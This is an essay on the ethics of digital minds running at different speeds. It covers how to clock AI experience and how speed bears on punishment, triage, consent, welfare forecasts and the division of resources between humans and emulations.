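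The model spent ten seconds producing text. Counting steps, it went through 400 seconds of experience in that time, which makes it forty times faster than a human, but counting arithmetic makes it about 140 times slower. People need some idea of whether a mind is fast or slow before they can be chronist towards fast or slow minds, and these two measures give opposite results.

Arithmetic and wall time are among the worse clocks. Arithmetic measures how much work gets done, and a larger brain can do more work in a second without living through more time. Doubling the number of parameters would double the arithmetic, but it's hard to see why this should make the same reply feel twice as long. Wall time depends on how many other people are using the system. If heavy use meant that the same 500 tokens took fifty seconds to produce, every internal step would still be the same.

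Tokens are a more natural unit, because each one depends on those before it, much as one thought leads to the next. But engineers decide how to divide text into tokens, and text in a language they didn't have in mind can take several times as many tokens as the same text in English. A large model can also take fewer steps than there are tokens, because in one common technique a small model drafts several tokens and the large model then checks them together.

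The number of sequential steps is the closest of these clocks to what makes an emulation fast or slow. But it is hard to convert into human time, because a layer of a language model does far more than a single neuron, and there is no evidence that 100 layers correspond to a second of human life.

Counting conversations helps to answer the separate question of how many minds there are. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey found it plausible that today's leading models have experiences scattered in small amounts across brief "person"-moments. If each conversation is its own short-lived subject, we can't add up the time of many conversations and attribute it to one fast mind.

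### A pause of a thousand years

The first two rows of the table differ by the five minutes the user spent reading. Leaving out those minutes seems right, because no computation was taking place for that conversation. Campero and colleagues quote a puzzle from Shiller about a much longer pause. Suppose somebody stops a computation halfway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. Does the experience last for all that time, or does the subject feel nothing in between?

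If the experience is an emulation's one-second headache and it stretches over the pause, the emulation has a headache for more than a thousand years, which is hard to believe. The operator could save the emulation's state to a disk and switch off the computer, leaving only stored numbers that nothing was processing. If a stored headache hurt, making fifty backup copies would presumably multiply the pain by fifty. It's more plausible that the emulation has half a second of headache, then another half-second, and doesn't notice the gap.

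If a pause of 1,000 years adds nothing to the headache, then a pause of an hour, or of a few milliseconds while the hardware works on somebody else's conversation, shouldn't either. People who measure pain by clock time can accept this, because they already leave out the hours a patient spends under deep anaesthesia and can leave out pauses for the same reason.

But they then need to say when a computation is running. Shiller also imagines a computer whose clock ticks once in a thousand years, and asks whether its experiences would come and go. If there is no experience between ticks, as seemed possible for Simone's slow reruns, anyone who timed the machine by the wall clock would count centuries in which there was nobody to feel anything.

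### Whether physical timing matters

The timescale of a digital mind is puzzling because, as with Turing machines, the time between steps isn't part of the computation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026), says this time could be a microsecond or a million years. A living brain can't stop for a million years and then finish its thought. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

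Timing can also matter to a computer. Campero and colleagues cite Ritchie and Klein, who argue that in real-time computing, getting the timing right is part of the task. An airbag controller that detects a crash correctly but two seconds late has failed. Campero and colleagues think this calls for a richer idea of computation, but they don't treat it as a reason to rule out conscious computers. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano is investigating whether brain circuits inherently keep time. He tests this on slices of brain tissue kept alive in the laboratory, according to a podcast episode from The Transmitter (2025).

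How much timing would limit a mind's speed depends on which kind of timing matters. If only the relative timing of its parts matters, a mind can run at any speed, as in Simone's reruns, provided all its parts change speed together. Speeding up only its vision or its memory could turn it into a different mind.

A mind's speed relative to its surroundings might also matter. The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a mind that runs slower than real time inside a simulation that also contains its surroundings. The mind would notice no difference, because everything around it slows down equally. An emulation that ran at a thousand times human speed and shared our world would notice, because in one clock year it would live a thousand years among people who seemed to take hours to finish a sentence. It would start out as a copy of a particular person, but it's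 doubtful that much of that person's character would survive.

There is a strict limit on how fast a conscious mind can run only if experience needs a minimum amount of physical time. Such a minimum might have left Simone's fastest rerun with no experiences. Suppose that one of Herzog's 450-millisecond windows, when sped up, must still last at least 50 milliseconds to produce an experience. An emulation could then run nine times faster than its original and stay conscious, but not a thousand times faster. Nobody has shown that such a minimum exists. If it did, speed would help determine whether a system had experiences at all, and it would be correct to ignore the supposed pain of an extremely fast emulation.

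### How forecasters deal with speed

Shiller's 2026 estimates count systems that have enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. They are therefore not counts of conscious systems. One method divides the computing power available for digital minds by the amount needed for one second of one mind. For a small language model with seven billion parameters, Shiller treats 100 tokens as a second:

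2 operations × 7 billion parameters × 100 tokens = 1.4 trillion operations

On Carlsmith's estimate, a human brain needs about 700 times as much computing power as the small model, so the number of possible digital minds depends heavily on which amount each mind needs. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, if digital minds get 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power, there is room for about 32 million minds that each need as much as a brain, or 23 billion that each need as much as the small model. The second figure assumes that each mind runs at 100 tokens a second. At the speed of human speech, 100 tokens would take thirty seconds, so there would be room for thirty times as many.

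This calculation estimates how many seconds of experience would take place in each clock second, assuming that the systems have experiences. It therefore doesn't distinguish many slow minds from a few fast ones. The computing power for 32 million emulations at human speed could instead run 32,000 of them at a thousand times human speed. The estimate is the right quantity if subjective duration matters. If clock time matters instead, the fast population would have a thousandth as much at stake as the slow one.

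Shiller's other method starts from what people might want digital minds for. The median estimates add up to 4.8 million minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. To compare different kinds, Shiller multiplies the number of each by a score for its traits and by the hours it is active. A virtual friend is active for six hours a week, while a "simulant", a character living in a simulated world, is active for all 168. The two have the same trait score, so one simulant counts as much as 28 friends. These are clock hours, so if the simulant ran at a hundredth of human speed, it would have about 1.7 hours of experience a week, while a friend running at human speed would have six.

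Shiller sees no obvious reason for virtual friends to spend much more subjective time on a conversation than the person they are talking to. But they might "overthink" every remark if computing became cheap enough.

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. For many of the questions, they told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be based on machine learning and would arrive by 2040. The experts' median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans within ten.

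One participant calculated that a trillion minds, each using as much computing as a human brain, would need 10²⁷ operations a second. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the whole world has about a thirtieth of that capacity by 2050, and in the most optimistic one it has three times as much. If the small model is the right benchmark, a trillion minds would need about 4 percent of the moderate total.

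The question most directly about speed concerned "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with more than a thousand times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Faster hardware is one way to create them. The experts' median estimate was that super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5 percent of all digital minds' welfare ten years after the first digital mind is created. The mean was 23.1 percent, and the most common answer was zero.

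Those answers mix doubts about engineering with doubts about ethics. Some participants thought that nobody would be able to build such minds in ten years, or would have a commercial reason to. But one participant, answering another question, pointed out that if welfare depends on objective duration, experiencing more in the same time would not raise a mind's capacity for welfare. Running slightly more than a thousand times faster than a human makes an emulation a super-beneficiary if subjective duration counts, but not if objective duration does. Caviola and Saad didn't tell participants which to assume, so the 7.5 percent figure can't be used to forecast how fast digital minds will run.

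The survey also left out slow minds, probably unintentionally. Caviola and Saad asked participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, because people disagree about how to treat huge populations of minds with very small capacities. If subjective duration counts toward welfare, and capacity means how much welfare a mind can have in a clock hour, an emulation running at a tenth of human speed would fall below that threshold, even if it were an exact copy of a participant.

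## Punishment, relief and shares for minds of different speeds

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a four-year prison sentence, the severity of the punishment can depend greatly on which clock is used. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 4,000 years in four calendar years, and would experience four years in about a day and a half. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would experience only about a day and a half in four calendar years, and would have to be held for 4,000 calendar years to experience four. The same ratios apply to shorter waits.

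| Event | Clock time | Experienced by a mind 1,000 times faster | Experienced by a mind 1,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in treating a pain | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| Overnight wait for a reply | 15 hours | 1 year 8 months | 54 seconds |
| Cooling-off period for a contract | 14 days | 38 years | 20 minutes |
| Prison sentence | 4 years | 4,000 years | 35 hours |

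### Four years in prison

Kolber (2008), a law professor, points out that someone who imprisons dangerous offenders only to keep them away from other people has no obligation to consider how differently they experience punishment. The public needs protection for a period of clock time, so equal clock terms for fast and slow offenders look justified. But if a court chose four years because offenders tend to become less dangerous in that time, the emulation may have changed as much by the second day.

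People who think offenders deserve to suffer a penalty have to say how to measure it. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, argues that two people who serve equal terms in the same prison are not punished equally if one copes and the other is in torment. He also argues that deterrence depends on experience, because people respond to what they expect to suffer. A threat of four experienced years should deter the emulation about as well as it deters a human, and the other 3,996 years would add little.

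*Punishment as Suffering* (Gray 2010) contrasts this subjectivist approach with objective ones. A court that takes an objective approach can refuse to shorten a sentence for an offender who finds prison unusually hard, but it must still decide whether to count time by the calendar or by the speed of the offender's mind. If the punishment is loss of liberty, the emulation loses 4,000 years in which it could have worked, learned and seen friends, however it feels about them. Mogensen's doubts about subjective duration don't settle which measure to use, because his argument is about pain and other feelings. He leaves open how to measure duration for other things that make a life go well.

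If experienced time measures the loss, a judge who gives the emulation four clock years punishes it a thousand times more heavily than a human for the same crime, which is chronism unless public safety requires it. If clock time measures the loss, releasing the emulation after 35 hours, or four years of its experience, gives it a thousandth of the human penalty, and human prisoners would have good reason to complain. A court could avoid the choice by running the emulation at human speed for four years, so that both measures agree. But any friends still running at full speed would live through 4,000 years before its release.

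In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache discusses using speed to make sentences harsher. A prison could run an uploaded criminal a million times faster than normal, so that a 1,000-year sentence took eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow several hundred years of rehabilitation. Roache doesn't advocate this, and doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether uploading moves a person or copies them. One reader objected that states already have whips and racks but refuse to use them because such suffering is wrong.

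If subjective duration counts, the reader's objection is strong, because the prison would inflict more suffering in eight and a half hours than any human has ever endured. If clock time counts, the prisoner suffers for only eight and a half hours, and the punishment isn't especially severe. Only someone who thinks a crime can deserve a thousand years of misery has a reason to want this punishment. The objection is to its cruelty, and would be just as strong if the prisoner were a human who could live for a thousand years.

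### Which patient to treat first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's. Suppose a human and the thousandfold emulation are in equally intense pain, and a nurse needs ten minutes to treat each of them. Whichever she treats second has to wait ten minutes, which would be almost seven days of the emulation's own time.

The emulation should clearly go first if subjective duration counts, and the order makes no difference if clock time counts. Mogensen's suggestion about gaps in experience limits how much extra weight the emulation's pain can have, but never makes it count for less than the human's. So a nurse who is confident that both patients feel pain can treat the emulation first without settling the dispute. Making the emulation wait because ten minutes "is nothing" would be chronism if subjective duration counts.

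The choice is harder if the human is in agony and the emulation has a mild headache. By the clock, the human has more pain, but in experienced time, a week of mild headache might add up to more pain than ten minutes of agony. The nurse can test herself for bias by imagining a choice between sparing one human ten minutes of agony and sparing another a week of mild headache. If she would relieve the agony in both cases, her choice doesn't come from prejudice against fast minds.

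A patient running at a thousandth of human speed experiences a ten-minute wait as 0.6 seconds, so it seems reasonable to treat a human in equal pain first. But if faster patients keep arriving, the slow one may never be treated. After six weeks, it has been in pain for an hour of its own time. It is undecided whether that counts as an hour's worth of pain or six weeks' worth. Under either answer, a hospital commits chronism if it forgets the patient because it never seems to complain.

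### Comparing a virtual human with a papercut

These cases assume that the nurse can compare pain in a brain with pain in a computer. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) argue that such comparisons are important and difficult, but might be possible. They imagine Fob, a virtual human with a severed virtual artery, and Jeff, a biological human with a papercut. They think that if there is a real chance Fob is suffering, we should at least ask who has more at stake.

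Researchers can compare animals using outward signs because animals share a biological history. Digital minds may differ in origin, structure and function, so the same sign might not mean the same thing in each. Fischer and Sebo reply that a rough comparison is often enough. Someone who can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house doesn't need to know exactly how much each would suffer. They also recommend checking whether a decision would change if the estimates were wrong.

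Speed can change decisions that otherwise look safe. In one illustration, the worst an elephant can feel is −0.9 and the worst an ant can feel is −0.009. An elephant that is 10 percent as badly off as it could be scores −0.09, and an ant that is 50 percent as badly off as it could be scores −0.0045. These scores don't account for how long each animal suffers. If subjective duration counts, and the elephant and the original ant experience time at the same rate, an emulated copy of the ant running at twenty times the original's speed would suffer as much per clock hour as the elephant.

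Fischer and Sebo also ask whether a firefighter could use cognitive complexity and longevity to choose between an ant in a physical house and a virtual human in a virtual one. Longevity also depends on whether it is measured in clock time or experienced time. A virtual human that runs a thousand times faster than us and has one clock month left to live would experience about 83 more years, but an ant with a year to live would outlast it by the calendar.

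Speed also affects how urgently someone needs help. If Fob ran at a thousandth of human speed and his artery bled equally slowly, a doctor could spend ten minutes on Jeff's finger and still reach Fob within a second of Fob's own time. Treating the papercut first would then be justified, however we measure pain.

Fischer and Sebo hope that trustworthy AI systems may one day describe their experiences, which ants can't do. Such descriptions might help us compare how intense two pains are, but they would help less with comparing speed, because each mind presumably finds its own pace normal.

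### Time to think and time to wait

A cooling-off period exists to let people think again. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed can do fourteen days of thinking in about 20 minutes of clock time, but a human lawyer couldn't advise it that quickly. A fair rule would give it enough of its own time to think and enough clock time to get help.

The slow mind would need 38 clock years for fourteen days of thought. If it is digital, a court could lend it enough computing power to run at human speed for two weeks. This would take about as much computing in total as 38 years at its usual speed, and nobody else would have to wait. Because the purpose of the period is to give people time to think, refusing this help when it is affordable would be chronism, whichever clock is right for measuring pain.

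Agreements can also last too long. A one-year employment contract commits the thousandfold emulation to a thousand years of work. Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. They add that consent may not protect an AI if someone designed it to agree, or made huge numbers of copies of an unusually compliant individual. Speed is another reason for caution, because a person's wishes can change completely over centuries. Renewing the emulation's consent once a year by its own clock would mean asking it about every nine hours of calendar time. An employer who would never hold a human to a thousand-year contract, but holds an emulation to one because only one calendar year passes, is treating it unfairly because of its speed.

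Waiting for a human to reply needn't be a burden. An emulation could pause itself when its manager goes home at six and resume when she answers at nine the next morning. If pauses add nothing to experience, the answer would seem immediate. A manager who could easily let the emulation pause has no good excuse for making it stay awake through what it would experience as 20 months.

### Superhuman claims to resources

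*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses what could happen if digital minds were super-beneficiaries, far better than humans at turning resources into welfare. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings that gain so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give them everything.

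Speed is one of nine routes to this efficiency that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Their argument about speed goes roughly like this:

1. Digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans.
2. The benefit of a longer life seems to depend on subjective years.
3. Running faster requires more hardware, but at first the cost rises only about in proportion to speed.
4. So a digital mind can keep turning money into more life, which humans usually can't do nearly as well.

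A rich human can buy a more comfortable year, but can't fit two years of experience into it. An emulation could do so by running twice as fast on twice the computing budget, until it came close to the limits of the technology.

A common reply to arguments of this kind is that we have a duty to help existing minds but not to create happy new ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an existing digital mind can benefit from running faster. If a thousand extra years would be good for it, it has a claim to them even on many views that deny any duty to create new minds.

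Mogensen disputes the second step, and if he is right, running one mind a thousand times faster may add little or nothing to its welfare. But the same computing power could run a thousand emulations at human speed. Each would have a full clock year of experience every year, so together they could still have a very strong claim. Copying is another of the nine routes, and so are low living costs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life by the clock.

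Measuring welfare by the clock also favours running many slow minds. The computing power for a thousand happy emulations at human speed could run a million at a thousandth of that speed. Together they would have a thousand times as many clock years of happiness, although each would experience less than nine hours a year. Someone who wanted to maximise happiness by the clock would have reason to keep slowing minds down until the memory to store more of them became too expensive. This seems as hard to accept as giving nearly everything to a few very fast minds.

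### Three ways to divide a budget

Suppose a health service has £1,200 to divide among three patients whose pain is equally intense. One runs ten times faster than a human and will be in pain for two clock hours. A human will be in pain for four hours. The third patient runs at a tenth of human speed and will be in pain for ten. This is how the money divides if each patient's share is proportional to the hours that count:

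| Rule | Fast patient | Human | Slow patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern for each subjective hour (20, 4 and 1 hours) | £960 | £192 | £48 |
| Equal concern for each clock hour (2, 4 and 10 hours) | £150 | £300 | £750 |
| Equal shares for each individual | £400 | £400 | £400 |

The fast patient gets priority if we count subjective hours, and the slow one does if we count clock hours. If subjective duration measures pain, counting clock hours means spending £750 on one hour of suffering and only £150 on twenty. If clock duration measures pain, counting subjective hours means neglecting the patient who suffers longest. The choice between the rules is undecided because it depends on which duration measures pain, and that is disputed.

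Equal shares avoid that dispute but ignore how much each patient needs. This is reasonable for goods that shouldn't depend on need, such as a vote, but less so for painkillers, since the patients differ in how much pain they have whichever clock is used. A service that aimed to relieve as much pain as possible would spend each pound where it relieved the most, rather than follow any of these rules exactly, and that could mean giving one patient everything.

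If the cost of running a digital mind rises in proportion to its speed, and we ignore the cost of memory, equal sums would give emulations equal subjective lifetimes, though faster ones would spend the money sooner. Giving faster emulations a bigger allowance would reward whoever had the most hardware to begin with, and owners could claim more just by speeding up their emulations.

A basic income shared with humans is harder to divide. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiplied quickly, an equal payment to everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money to produce equal benefits might buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. Avoiding both results would require favouring humans, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. Limits on copying needn't be chronist, because their purpose is to stop the money running out,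 whatever speed the copies run at.

### Humans as the slow minds

In a society run by emulations that think a thousand times faster than humans, humans could suffer from chronism. A court that set deadlines by the emulations' clock could give a human only 43 minutes to answer a lawsuit. A fast observer might also tire of waiting for a human's reply and decide that nobody was there.

Humans could also lose political control. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, an enormous majority of digital minds would have power over taxes and property. In a later paper, they argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Being outvoted isn't chronism in itself, since people can lose a fair election.

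Speed also complicates the timing of elections. If they take place every four clock years, the emulations live under each government for 4,000 subjective years. If they take place every four subjective years, humans have to vote every 35 hours. The emulations could govern their own simulated cities on a fast timetable, but decisions about shared taxes or war would need a timetable that humans could follow. Humans can't speed up, but emulations can slow down or pause during those decisions. Refusing to do so would be chronism if it was safe and only a minor burden. If a rival group could take over during the pause, the emulations would have a good reason to refuse.

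Humans could be in danger even if nobody meant to harm them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their usual historical intervals, but on digital timescales, humans would have to live through implausibly many of them in a lifetime. For example, if emulations running a thousand times faster than humans had one upheaval per subjective century, there would be 500 upheavals in fifty clock years. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and economic protections.

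Faster minds might also decide that human interests matter less. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how this could follow from familiar principles. If concern should be in proportion to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and insects have even a millionth of the human capacity, then the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects outweigh humanity. About eight million emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could have as many subjective hours in a day as all eight billion humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether we should accept such conclusions or reject the principles behind them.

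An emulation that gives its own clock hour a thousand times the weight of a human's undervalues humans only if clock time is the right measure. Humans who count a turtle's hour of pain as fifteen minutes could hardly object to that weighting. But whichever measure is right, it would be chronism for the emulation to care less about an experienced hour of human pain than about an equally intense experienced hour of its own just because humans are slow, and those humans could object to that.

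Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who cares only about total welfare, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could still do very well, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth. If total wealth grew 100,000-fold, the human share would be ten times all the wealth that exists today. Bostrom and Shulman later mention a larger minimum, in which existing humanity controls perhaps 10 percent of accessible resources, but they think the case for it is weaker than the case for giving everyone access to a fantastically good life.

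Reserving a share for humans is unequal treatment, and Shulman and Bostrom worry that defending it could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest asking whether we would accept a similar arrangement among biological beings. Many societies protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. By that comparison, a small guaranteed share for humans is justified as long as it takes little from the other minds and leaves none of them in misery.

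### Changing a mind's speed

Suppose an emulation runs at human speed and has ten years left, and its owner halves its speed to save money. Its loss depends on whether its life is limited by a fixed end date or by a fixed amount of computing.

| Speed and limit | Clock years left | Subjective years left |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 | 10 |
| Half speed, with the same switch-off date | 10 | 5 |
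| Half speed, with the same total computing | 20 | 10 |

If an owner halves an emulation's speed but keeps the same switch-off date, the emulation loses half of its remaining experience. This is a serious loss if subjective duration counts, but not if clock time does. If the owner instead keeps the total computing the same, the emulation runs for twice as long and loses no experience. If clock time measures welfare, slowing it this way would double the value of a happy life or the badness of a miserable one.

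Slowing someone down can also harm their relationships, whether welfare is measured in subjective or objective time. At a thousandth of human speed, an emulation would experience less than nine hours while its daughter grew a year older. Speeding it up could separate them too, because at a thousand times human speed it would live through 19 years in a week away from her. Bostrom and Shulman list much greater mental speed among the possible benefits for uploaded humans, but whether a particular person benefits may depend on who else speeds up.

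An owner who slows a mind only to save money may wrong it without being chronist, since its pace wasn't the reason for the treatment. The owner would become chronist by then ignoring the mind's complaints because it was slow. Slowing a mind might also be the kindest option. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete digital minds and replace them with more productive ones, and most minds would presumably rather run slowly than not at all.

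Creating a slow mind is different from slowing down an existing one, because the new mind has no faster life to lose. Shulman and Bostrom observe that programmers may have no natural default when they choose a digital mind's preferences, and the same seems true of its speed. Programmers still have responsibilities, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that creators may owe special duties to their own artificial minds, as parents do to their children. A slow mind with a good life and enough help to deal with faster ones may have nothing to complain about.

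An existing mind should have a say before anyone changes its speed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind review changes to it and veto them after seeing the effects. An owner could save an emulation before slowing it, then run the saved version at the original speed to judge the result. Any appeal should also take place at the original speed. If the owner slowed the emulation to a thousandth of human speed and then gave it a week to object, it would have about ten minutes to think.
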